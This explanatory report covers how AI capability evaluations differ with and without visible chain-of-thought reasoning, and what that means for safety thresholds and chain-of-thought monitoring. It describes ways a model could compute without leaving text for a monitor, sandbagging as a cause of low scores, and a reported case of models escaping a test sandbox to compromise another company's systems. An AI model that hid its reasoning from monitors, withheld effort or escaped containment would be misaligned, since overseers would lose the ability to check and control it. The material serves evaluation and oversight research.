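# Reporting AI capability evaluations with and without visible reasoning

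## Two scores for one model, and the decisions that rest on them

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Evaluators can give a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, the same test in two ways, either letting it write out its reasoning before it answers or requiring the answer immediately. Models usually score higher when they can write out their reasoning, sometimes by a very large margin. People now cite both scores when arguing about whether a powerful model is safe to release, but the two scores are evidence for different things.

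### Tokens, forward passes and written reasoning

A large language model is a neural network, made of simple calculating units arranged in layers, that developers train on huge amounts of text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. The software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* (2026) describes how repeating this operation produces text.

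A *forward pass* is one run through the network's layers and produces one token, so a 200-token answer takes 200 passes. Because the number of layers is fixed, a single pass can do only a limited number of calculation steps in sequence. But each token the model writes becomes input to later passes, so the model can write down an intermediate result and use it in those passes.

*Visible reasoning*, or *chain of thought* (CoT), is intermediate text that a model writes before or while producing its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives an example adapted from real responses. The prompt is a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it drowns. A model that answered immediately gave "sugar cube", then went through the riddle line by line explaining why a sugar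 cube fitted. A model that reasoned first tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settled on the coffee bean. Both wrote plenty of text, but only text written before the answer could change it.

An ordinary model will often produce visible reasoning if the prompt asks for it. A *reasoning model* produces it because of its training, in which developers reward correct final answers and so reinforce whatever written steps led to them. The reasoning models in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, write a marked-off thinking block before the final answer.

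A *no-CoT run* is an evaluation run in which the model must answer without writing intermediate reasoning anywhere, inside such a block or outside it. The *reasoning gap* is the score with visible reasoning minus the no-CoT score on the same tasks. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) measured it for three models. One, Qwen-7B, solved 23.1% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, without visible reasoning and 91.1% with it, a gap of 68 points. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test across academic and professional subjects, the same model scored 74.1% without visible reasoning and 78.7% with it. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the gap was negative, with scores of 74.4% without visible reasoning and 45.7% with it. A reasoning gap therefore describes one model on one set of tasks, and a gap measured on school maths can't be applied to, say, virology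 without testing again.

### What a dangerous-capability evaluation is for

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes ordinary benchmarks, which test whether a model can do a task, from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what the model can enable a particular actor to accomplish or, in some cases, what it can accomplish itself. The guide's examples show how large the gap between a skill and a harm can be. In one study, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found that AI had no significant effect on whether people finished the multi-stage work. The second case, in which the model itself acts, is no longer hypothetical.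 In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company.

Scores in these evaluations depend heavily on how the evaluators run them. CSIS lists prompts, tools, the software around the model, time and the user's expertise as factors that affect the result. *Elicitation* is the use of prompting, tools, examples and training to bring out a model's best performance. When evaluators do this badly, the score falls below what the model could reach under the stated conditions, which is called *under-elicitation*. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Permission to write out reasoning is one of those conditions, and the GSM8K scores suggest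 that it makes a very large difference on some tasks.

Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations because they have tied decisions to the results. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the April 2025 revision of the company's safety rules, set two thresholds, "High" for models that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and "Critical" for models that could introduce unprecedented ones. The revised rules, *Preparedness Framework v2*, committed OpenAI not to deploy a model that reached either threshold until it had built safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk.

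These levels have consequences. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated a model as Critical for the first time, on the ground that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. (The levels themselves may change: according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was already rewriting the framework in August.)

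For a model below the thresholds, the developer's argument for safety is usually that the model could not do the harm even if someone wanted it to. This is an *inability claim*, which supports a safety decision by stating that a model cannot do a specified dangerous thing under specified conditions. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, list inability alongside three other arguments: that control measures would stop the model, that the model is trustworthy although it could do harm, and that a credible AI adviser vouches for safety. Inability is the simplest of the four to argue. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example of claiming that a system is safe because it crosses none of a set of capability thresholds, and predicts that early safety arguments will rely on claims of this kind.

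*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer can argue from failed tests to such a claim, using cyberattacks as the example. The developer first identifies a way the model could lead to harm, such as a technical non-expert using it to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. It then picks proxy tasks, such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the contestant must break into a practice system, and runs the model on them in several set-ups. If the model does badly, the developer infers that it would also do badly at the real thing. This inference assumes that the tasks and test conditions are representative of the real world, and the template includes that assumption as a separate claim.

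Real inability claims can be vague about this. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praised the clarity of the argument but found it unclear whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or the model together with tools, long-term memory and supporting software. Those systems have different abilities, as do a model that is allowed to reason in writing and one that is not.

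### Ability and oversight

A model's scores with and without visible reasoning can answer two questions. The *ability question* is what the model can do, for a user or by itself, with no restrictions on its reasoning. The *oversight question* is what it can do without leaving readable reasoning behind.

Threshold decisions like the one about Astra depend mainly on the ability question. The oversight question matters because developers have begun to rely on reading what their models write. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, in which an automated monitor reads a model's chain of thought and flags suspicious passages so that people or software can block the action or look more closely. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described monitoring across most of the company's internal and external uses of its frontier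 models, and noted that a model that writes its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. Later that month, the company proposed that the first threshold in a common industry standard should prioritize monitorability, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

A chain-of-thought monitor has nothing to read if the model can do the dangerous thing without writing. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish a *necessity* to think out loud from a *propensity* to do so. A model with only the propensity might stop thinking out loud if its training changes or it learns that someone is reading, but a model that needs written steps can't stop and still complete the task. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) turns this into an argument with two parts. The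 first is that the model lacks the dangerous capability without its chain of thought, and the second is that monitoring would detect any dangerous capability that the chain of thought adds. The first part claims inability only without the chain of thought, so no-CoT runs are the natural evidence for it. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, by ryan_greenblatt, addresses a related worry. It treats opaque reasoning ability as a key risk factor for scheming (a model covertly working towards goals of its own) and uses maths problems answered immediately as a proxy for that ability.

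If a model fails a task in a no-CoT run, the failure is direct evidence on the oversight question, because the test imposed the condition that the question is about. But it is evidence about that task only. Korbak and colleagues point out that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, and a model that fails at long puzzles could still manage those.

The same failure is almost no evidence that the model lacks the ability, because a user who wants help with an attack will let the model reason, and a model acting by itself will reason if its set-up permits it. An evaluator who saw only Qwen-7B's 23.1% on GSM8K would have called it poor at school maths, though the same model could solve nine problems in ten when allowed to reason.

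The developer could perhaps ship the model with reasoning switched off, but it could then no longer argue from inability. Goemans and colleagues define inability as the system not being capable of the harmful thing "even absent any safeguards", and a ban on written reasoning is a safeguard. A model that is harmless only while the ban holds falls under what Clymer and colleagues call control, and the developer must explain why nobody will get round the ban.

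Success in a no-CoT run counts as evidence of what a model can do overall, because a model that is allowed to reason can also answer at once. For example, Qwen-7B scored 74.4% on programming without visible reasoning and 45.7% with it, and the higher score is better evidence of its ability. A high no-CoT score can therefore raise an estimate of a model's ability, while a low one gives hardly any reason to reduce it.

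The score with visible reasoning does not settle the oversight question either. A model may write two pages of reasoning before an answer it could have given immediately, and its score would look the same as if it had needed every line.

### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, a developer uses 100 tasks as a proxy for a dangerous ability and gives the model one attempt at each. A model that solves at least 50 reaches the developer's capability threshold and needs stronger safeguards. The model solves 62 tasks with visible reasoning and 9 in a no-CoT run on the same tasks, a reasoning gap of 53 tasks.

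Using a count as the threshold is a simplification. Goemans and colleagues deliberately word theirs qualitatively because they think evaluators cannot yet reliably measure risk against a numerical limit. But a count makes the stakes easy to see. A developer that published only the score of 9 would appear far below its own threshold, while one that published only the 62 would be over it.

The score of 62 remains valid evidence of the model's ability, despite the 9. Which score to compare with the threshold depends on the threshold's purpose, which a later section discusses. The 9 should help answer the oversight question, but it is ambiguous because at least three explanations would produce the same score. Luck is not the source of the ambiguity. If the 100 tasks were a random draw from a larger pool of similar ones, a standard 95% interval around the 9 would run from about 5% to 16%, far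 below 62.

The model may be able to solve most of these tasks only by writing out its reasoning, so it fails when the evaluators prevent it from doing so. This is a *reasoning-dependent failure*, and a developer who relies on monitoring would like this explanation to be true.

The test may instead have understated how many tasks the model can solve without writing any reasoning, because the prompt was clumsy or the format left out something that would have helped. Schulz calls this undershooting and mentions one surprising cause. Some models do better with meaningless filler tokens before the answer, apparently because the extra positions give them more room to compute, so a run without filler would miss that ability.

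Or the model may have held back, solving less than it could have under exactly these conditions. Such *withheld effort* is called *sandbagging* when the model conceals its ability, for example to avoid restrictions. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the areas for which it is still developing threat models and evaluations.

These explanations call for different checks, and more than one can be true. Suppose the model could solve 25 of the 62 tasks without writing anything. Then 37 tasks depend on written reasoning, and 16 are missing from the no-CoT score because of a poor test, withheld effort or both. The developer would see the same scores, 62 and 9, if the model could solve only 9 tasks without written reasoning.

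## What written reasoning adds to a model's ability

A model may need written reasoning when a task contains steps that have to happen in order. The number of such steps is the task's *serial depth*. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a serial depth of three, because a machine can add four pairs at the same time, then two pairs of results, then the last two. A treasure hunt with eight clues, each leading to the next, has a serial depth of eight.

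### How a written token adds depth

Nearly all language models are *transformers*, networks in which a stack of layers processes every position in the text. At each position, a layer combines what the previous layer computed for that position and the earlier ones, then passes the result to the next layer. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 of these layers. Layers 21 to 32 can use a result that first appears at layer 20, but layer 10 can't because it has already run. After layer 32, the model has to produce a token, even if the calculation is incomplete.

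A written intermediate result re-enters at the bottom of the stack, so the next pass has all 32 layers available for the steps that follow. A longer prompt doesn't have this effect. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, explain that extra text gives a pass more width, meaning room for calculations side by side, while only a token that the model produces and reads back adds depth. (For the same reason, they argue, filler tokens help only with work that a model can do in parallel.)

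The researchers measured this limit by training small transformers from scratch to solve a problem about rotations in one pass. An object has 60 possible orientations, and the model must name its final orientation after a sequence of rotations. The order of the rotations matters, so counting how often each one occurs isn't enough. Networks with two layers could follow about 8 rotations, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. These numbers exceed the number of layers because one layer can combine several rotations at once, but each network still had a limit, which did not change when the inputs were longer.

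Networks that wrote down the orientation after every rotation solved sequences of every length tested, up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced this written record with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about what guessing among 60 orientations would give. Networks trained to record only some of the intermediate orientations also did no better than guessing.

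### What the theory proves

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out which problems a transformer can solve when the number of tokens it may write before answering is a given function of the input length, *n*.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in the class TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve |
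| About log *n* | At most what a computer can do with working memory of about log *n* |
| About *n* | Everything a finite-state machine can do, and somewhat more |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The circuits in the first row consist of simple logic gates, including gates that check whether most of their inputs are 1. They can count and can be very wide, but their depth does not grow with the length of the input. Mathematicians generally believe, but have not proved, that such circuits cannot simulate every *finite-state machine*, a device that reads symbols one at a time and remembers only which of a fixed set of states it is in. A machine of this kind with 60 states can solve the rotation problem. The standard conjectures also imply that these circuits cannot always decide whether a route connects two points in a network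 of one-way streets.

The proof for the lower rows has a transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which updates a small part of its memory at each step. Merrill and Sabharwal show how the transformer can write one token for each step and look up earlier tokens when it needs them, so *t* tokens are enough to imitate *t* steps. A chain of only about log *n* tokens helps little, and they found no concrete problem for which it would be useful.

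Li, Liu and colleagues reached a related result in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises it, chain of thought lets a transformer with a constant number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers. In the proof, the transformer simulates a circuit by writing out the value of each gate in turn, so the number of tokens it needs grows in proportion to the number of gates.

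A model can also run its layers again through *latent thought*, in which it feeds its internal numerical state back into itself without turning it into words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) shows that the number of written steps grows with the total size of a calculation, while the number of latent rounds grows only with its depth. For the eight numbers above, that means about seven written steps or about three latent rounds, if the model is large enough to do each round's work in parallel. An advantage of chain of thought is that the software draws tokens at random, which lets a model estimate quantities that it could not feasibly count exactly. A model with enough latent rounds could do long serial calculations and leave no text for a monitor to read. The argument from fixed depth therefore applies only to models with a fixed number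 of internal rounds.

These theorems don't predict how a real model will perform on a test. The positive results show that suitable network settings exist under idealised assumptions about attention and normalisation, but training may never produce those settings. The negative results concern inputs that grow without limit. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, doubt how much such bounds matter in practice for leading models, which can have more than a hundred layers.

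Real models also fail on problems well within the theoretical limits. He and colleagues described the rotation problem in words to the Qwen3 models, which have between 4 and 32 billion parameters. Without written reasoning, none of them scored above 3%, even with only four rotations, and they did equally badly on variants that a shallow circuit can solve. A two-layer network trained for the task could follow eight rotations, so Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, probably did not fail at four because it had too few layers. More likely, its training never taught it to do this task in one pass. With written reasoning, Qwen3-32B scored 62%.

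### A question with two steps

A *two-hop question* is roughly the smallest task in which one step depends on another. In an example from Balesni and colleagues, the model must name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". It has to retrieve the performer, John Lennon, and then Lennon's spouse, Yoko Ono. Lennon is the *bridge entity*, the answer to the first step and the starting point of the second.

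Suppose the model stores the song's performer around layer 20 and Lennon's marriage around layer 10. In a single pass, it would identify Lennon about ten layers too late to look up his wife. If it is allowed to write "The performer is John Lennon", the name becomes part of the input, and later passes can retrieve the marriage around layer 10. If the model stores the two facts in the opposite order, a single pass could in principle be enough.

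Testing this on famous people is unreliable because the complete answer may have appeared in a model's training data, so Balesni and colleagues invented the facts. They generated 693 triplets, each with a person, that person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. For instance, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these facts, which means they trained the models further on a small, specialised set of texts.

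For 450 of the triplets, the training data included the separate facts and the two-hop questions, answered both step by step and immediately, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the training data included only the separate facts, in 30 paraphrases each, and the researchers saved the two-hop questions for the test.

All four models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly. They answered the new two-hop questions with high accuracy when they could write out the bridge entity, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. For the two open models, the researchers could also check the probability each model assigned to the correct city. It was about the same as for a city picked at random from the other answers, so the models showed no sign of having combined the facts or of narrowly missing the right answer.

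The researchers tried to fix this failure in Llama 3 8B with two separate experiments. In the first, they trained the earlier layers on the first fact and the later layers on the second, so that the facts would be in the right order for a single pass. In the second, they rewarded the model during training for representing the bridge entity internally. Neither change raised accuracy above chance. Layer order alone couldn't fully explain the failure, because facts scattered at random would be in the right order about half the time. The researchers suspect that the model learns "Hay" in one form, as an answer to produce, and can't use that form to look up another fact, but they did not test this.

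Llama 3 8B answered some two-hop questions without written reasoning when both facts appeared in the same training document. It also answered some when the researchers skipped the fine-tuning and put both facts in the prompt, mixed in with ten unrelated triplets. The earlier results therefore don't establish a firm limit that monitoring could rely on.

The success with shared documents is weaker evidence than it looks. If "Russ" and "Showing" always occur together, the model can learn to associate them directly, without going through Hay. The researchers acknowledge this possibility.

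The result of the other change is harder to explain away. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B an invented fact that connected to a real one, for example that a fictional woman's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked who created her favourite language, which requires knowing that Martin Odersky created Scala. No text could have linked the invented woman to Odersky, so the model had to combine the two facts. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without written reasoning. It knew the real facts only about 65% of the time, so it answered roughly a third of the questions for which it knew both facts. It is still unclear why using one real fact makes such a difference.

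Balesni and colleagues draw two warnings from this. A success without written reasoning may be spurious if the model memorised the answer or found a shortcut. A failure may also be spurious if it comes from an artificial set-up, such as facts added by fine-tuning, that differs from the way leading models acquire their knowledge. Had the researchers stopped after the first experiment, they could reasonably have concluded that language models cannot combine two facts in one pass, and they would have been wrong. (How far any single failure supports a claim of inability is the subject of a later section.)

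### How the gap varies between tasks

Sprague and colleagues found in *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (2024) that written reasoning helps mainly with mathematical and symbolic problems. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes their study as an analysis of more than 100 papers and 20 datasets.

Newer measurements show the same pattern in more detail. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-32B on 12 tasks with its thinking mode on and off. Nine of their results appear below, in per cent.

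| Task | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best sum of non-adjacent numbers in a list (Subsum) | 8.4 | 94.7 | 86.3 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 39.3 | 97.7 | 58.4 |
| Whether a path joins two points (Cycle) | 45.4 | 96.6 | 51.2 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 49.0 | 97.9 | 48.9 |
| Logic puzzles (Zebra) | 50.6 | 90.2 | 39.6 |
| Expert-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 63.8 | 21.2 |
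| Academic and professional subjects (MMLU) | 78.8 | 91.4 | 12.6 |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 77.6 | 82.3 | 4.7 |
| Questions about a story (QuALITY) | 92.6 | 97.3 | 4.7 |

The size of a gap depends partly on the score without reasoning, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. On the story questions, Qwen3-32B scored 92.6% without reasoning, so the gap could not have exceeded 7.4 points. On the path problem, where guessing would give 50%, the model went from no detectable ability to near-perfect accuracy, but the gap was still smaller than on competition maths. A multiple-choice format also makes gaps look narrower than they would if the model had to produce the answer itself. Xu and colleagues used this format for GSM8K, and guessing gives 20% on their version.

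In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) compared answers given after written reasoning with immediate answers on 25 tasks. Reasoning raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy from 2% to 89% on multistep arithmetic and from 70% to 75% on judging whether sentences about sport were plausible. It lowered the model's accuracy on recommending films from 66% to 60%, and Llama 3.1 8B lost ten points on the same task. Dedicated reasoning models can lose accuracy too. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) cites earlier work that found tasks on which OpenAI's o1-preview did up to 36.63% worse than a counterpart that answered directly.

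Broad labels such as "logic" do not reliably predict how much written reasoning helps. Two of the tasks that Mehrafarin and Konstas used involve seven objects and sound about equally hard. In one, the model tracks who holds what after a series of swaps, and written reasoning raised Qwen 2.5 7B's score from 13% to 74%. In the other, the model works out the order of the objects from a list of clues, and the score rose only from 50% to 52%. Results for arithmetic are just as uneven. In *Beyond Chains of Thought*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2025) had models decide, for example, whether 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5 and indicate the answer only by which language they replied in, so the models could not write out any working. Arithmetic was among the easier of the eight categories tested, but small models fail completely at the multistep arithmetic above when they have to answer at once.

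Their benchmark has no condition with written reasoning, so it cannot measure how much written reasoning improves scores, and they could not rule out that some models used shortcuts. But it does show that models can differ widely in their ability to reason without writing. On questions about what other people believe, GPT-4.5 scored 94.6% and the next-best model scored 65.2%.

To find the cause of these differences, Xu and colleagues trained probes, small add-on networks that predict the final answer from the model's internal state at each point in its reasoning. In the parity task, the model decides whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times. The probes did no better than chance on this task until the model had counted the last digit, when their accuracy rose above 90%. On simpler tasks, the internal state contained a rough indication of the answer almost from the beginning. The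 researchers then let Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning whenever this early signal was strong enough. At one setting, it skipped reasoning on about 16% of the common-sense questions and 12% of the MMLU questions, with almost no loss of accuracy overall. It still reasoned through all the maths, parity and path problems.

Parity is also an example of a gap that serial depth doesn't explain. The circuits in the first row of the theory table can count, so parity is within the theoretical limits on transformers. Xu and colleagues nevertheless take the near-chance score of Qwen3-32B without reasoning, 46.8%, as support for those limits. A gap can be wide because no single pass could do the task or because the model never learned to do it in one pass.

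Even when the gap is wide, a model may not need all the text it writes. Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train a 7-billion-parameter model on these same 12 tasks. Its reasoning averaged about 1,300 characters, compared with 10,600 for Qwen3-32B, yet it scored 98.3% on parity while the larger model scored 80.9%. Mehrafarin and Konstas adjusted a model's internal state once before it answered, and it then scored higher with about 19 tokens per question than with full chains of roughly 200. They calculated each adjustment from the model's own written reasoning and their knowledge of the correct answer, so the model couldn't reach this score unaided. The result still suggests that a few short written steps can provide much of the benefit of a long explanation.

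### Why a gap does not transfer

Even a gap averaged over many benchmarks is a poor guide to dangerous capabilities. The mean gap for Qwen 2.5 7B across the 25 tasks was 25 points, but gaps on individual tasks ranged from minus 6 to 87.

One subject can involve both recall and long calculations, so subject matter doesn't determine how much written reasoning will help either. GPQA covers expert knowledge in physics, chemistry and biology, and Xu and colleagues group it with the knowledge tasks. In one of its questions, the model gets the distance of a cosmic structure and the energy of an absorption line, and must work out what the same line would reveal in the Milky Way. It has to estimate how much the expansion of the universe has stretched the light, correct the energy and then recognise the line. A set of virology or hacking tasks could easily be just as mixed, with some questions that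 need one remembered fact and others that need a dozen dependent steps.

A developer who assumed that written reasoning usually helps as much as it does on competition maths might trust a monitor to catch a dangerous task that the model could do from recall, without writing anything. One who assumed that it usually helps as little as it does on common-sense questions might test the model only without reasoning and, on a task like Subsum, report a score of 8% when the model could reach 95% with reasoning.

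Balesni and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own experiments. The reasoning that worries safety researchers, such as a model working out how to exploit flaws in its own training, would often use facts already in the model's context. That is closer to the condition in which Llama 3 8B combined facts without written reasoning than to the condition in which all four models failed. The evaluator therefore has to run the actual dangerous-capability tasks with and without written reasoning, and compare the scores task by task as well as in total.

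## Running a fair test without visible reasoning

An evaluator who runs dangerous-capability tasks without visible reasoning has to stop the model from writing intermediate steps while giving it every other chance to do well. *Leakage* is intermediate reasoning that gets into a run meant to exclude it and makes the score too high, an error Schulz calls overshooting. The opposite error, under-elicitation, makes the score too low.

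For a developer who wants to rely on a chain-of-thought monitor, under-elicitation is more dangerous than leakage because it makes a model look as if it needs visible reasoning when it doesn't. Leakage makes the model's ability without visible reasoning look greater than it is. This is the safer error, though it might lead a developer to give up on a monitor that would have worked. Both errors are hard to avoid at once, because a rule strict enough to stop every leak can also stop the model from answering properly.

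### Why switching off the thinking block is not enough

Many reasoning models have a setting that turns off the thinking block. If a model doesn't, the evaluator can insert an empty thinking block so that the model starts its reply immediately. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) used this method with Kimi K2.5. In both cases, the model can still reason in its reply.

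One of their test questions asks for the age at which Mozart died plus 93. With the thinking block off, a model might reply that Mozart died at 35 and that 35 plus 93 is 128. This reply contains a short chain of thought, written in the answer instead of the thinking block. An evaluator whose software extracts only the last number would wrongly record a success without reasoning.

Telling a model not to reason visibly does not always work. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave models maths problems with the instruction "No explanation, no words, no reasoning, just the number." When they also asked the models to count before answering, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out explicit reasoning in roughly 60% of its outputs and Claude Opus 4.6 in roughly 90%, although both models are normally good at following such instructions.

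### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to cap the length of the reply. If the answer is a number, a cap of a few tokens leaves no room for reasoning. But the cap has to fit the longest correct answer, because a cap that is even slightly too short cuts off correct answers, which the evaluator then counts as failures. A dangerous task may call for a page of laboratory instructions, and a cap that long also leaves room for a page of reasoning.

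Another remedy is *prefilling*, in which the evaluator writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. If those words are "Answer:", the model normally gives its answer next. In the experiments by Baherwani and colleagues, this reduced the share of outputs in which Opus 4.5 reasoned aloud from 61.1% to 0.3%. However, prefilling puts the model in an unusual situation, since models seldom have to continue a reply that someone else began. It also works only for answers that can directly follow a colon, and some companies don't let outsiders prefill their models' replies.

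Multiple-choice questions that allow only a single letter leave even less room for visible reasoning, but they change the task from producing an answer to recognising one. A person trying to culture a virus isn't given four options, one of them correct. Random guessing would also score 25% on average.

For programming tasks, Schulz suggests requiring code without comments or explanatory text. He writes that constraints like these leave no room for intermediate reasoning, but that seems too strong for code, because a program can itself store intermediate results. For example, a model can compute a subtotal on one line, give it a sensible name and use it three lines later. The evaluator could require a single dense expression instead, but few people write programs that way, and a model may do badly at it for reasons unrelated to its reasoning ability.

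Whatever the format, some replies will contain visible reasoning, and the evaluator has to decide how to handle them. Counting them as successes credits the model for answers that the reasoning may have helped it reach. Counting them as failures penalizes the model for breaking the format rather than for getting the problem wrong. Discarding them creates a *selection effect*, because a model is more likely to reason aloud on hard problems, so the remaining problems are easier than average.

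This effect can be large, as it was for Opus 4.5. When Baherwani and colleagues discarded the 61.1% of outputs that contained reasoning, the model scored 67.4% on the remaining arithmetic problems. When they used prefilling, so that nearly every problem counted, it scored 57.0%. The second score is about ten points lower, although both exclude answers with written reasoning.

### Agents store their working in the task

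These remedies suit questions with short answers. Many dangerous-capability evaluations instead have the model work as an *agent*. The model issues a command, software runs it and adds the output to the model's input, and the cycle repeats, perhaps hundreds of times.

Suppose an agent has to break into a practice server. It lists the open ports, picks one, identifies the software and version running there, and searches for known flaws in that version. Even though the agent has written no commentary, its input now contains the port, the software's name and version, and a list of flaws, all of which every later forward pass can use. Each command and each output adds serial depth, just as a written line of reasoning does.

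Some of this storage is easy for an evaluator to recognise and forbid, such as a file of notes or a comment in a script that reminds the agent what to try next. It's much harder to know what to do about an informative file name, a search query that contains part of a plan, or a script that the agent writes, runs and corrects four times. Tools can also do the calculation. For example, an agent that can't multiply two long numbers internally can use a calculator.

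Forbidding all tool calls would remove the leak, but it would also make the task impossible. A more workable rule is to allow one bare command per turn, with no thinking block and no free text. The commands and their outputs still carry information forward, so calling this a no-CoT run overstates the restriction. The test can still be useful for the oversight question if the monitor also reads commands and files, because it then measures what the agent can do when the monitor has only its actions to read.

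Alternatively, the evaluator can record a successful run, stop it at various points, and ask the model for the next command without reasoning first. This comes closer to a true no-CoT test of each decision. But an agent that picks the right command nine times in ten will rarely get through forty commands without a mistake, so good results on single decisions don't show that it could finish the task. The model also benefits from any reasoning that went into the recorded run, such as the choice of a good target. Nobody seems to have a clean solution, and a strict no-CoT score may not exist for long agentic tasks.

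### Getting the best answer out of a silent model

Under-elicitation is a familiar problem in capability testing generally. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, point out that people have repeatedly found abilities in models that earlier tests had missed, sometimes long after the models' release. On dangerous tasks the most obvious cause is refusal, since a model that declines to answer scores zero whatever it knows. One of the two common elicitation methods described in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* deals with this by prompting a *helpful-only model*, a version that the developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. (The other is fine-tuning on the dangerous task itself.)

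A model may do poorly in a no-CoT run because it has had little practice at answering hard questions with a bare number. The usual remedy is to include a few example questions in the prompt, each followed immediately by its answer. Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, solved 0% of a set of four-digit multiplication problems without examples and 90.6% with ten. An evaluator who left out the examples would have concluded that the model couldn't solve these problems.

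Filler tokens can also raise the scores of newer models, without special training. Early tests on commercial models found no benefit, and the theory in the previous section suggests that filler should help only with work that a model can do in parallel. Baherwani and colleagues measured the effect in 13 leading models, giving each one ten worked examples and the same 1,000 problems per task. They put the numbers from 1 to 100 (about 200 tokens) between the question and the answer as filler, and did the same in the worked examples.

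The tests used four-digit multiplication and arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations on numbers between −99 and 99. A shorter example of the nested problems is 2 × ((1 + 3) − (15 mod 7)), which equals 6. The table shows results for ten of the models, in per cent.

| Model | Prefilling possible | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
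|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 61.7 | 91.7 | 65.7 | 72.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 23.2 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Yes | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Yes | 23.4 | 22.8 | 92.0 | 95.1 |
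| GLM-5 | Yes | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

The gain for Opus 4.5 is reliable because, with prefilling, few of its problems were excluded. Filler had no measurable effect on GLM-5 or Qwen3-235B on either task. DeepSeek V3.2 gained seven points on multiplication but none on arithmetic.

A model that gains nothing from filler on one task may still gain from it on another. Filler didn't help Kimi K2.5 with the nested arithmetic, but Brauer and colleagues found that filler raised its score from 31% to 46% on problems that require following a chain of simple equations. On the same equations, DeepSeek V3 went from 31.1% to 61.0% and Kimi K2 from 18.4% to 36.4%. A developer who tested DeepSeek V3 on these equations only without filler would have recorded about half the score it can reach.

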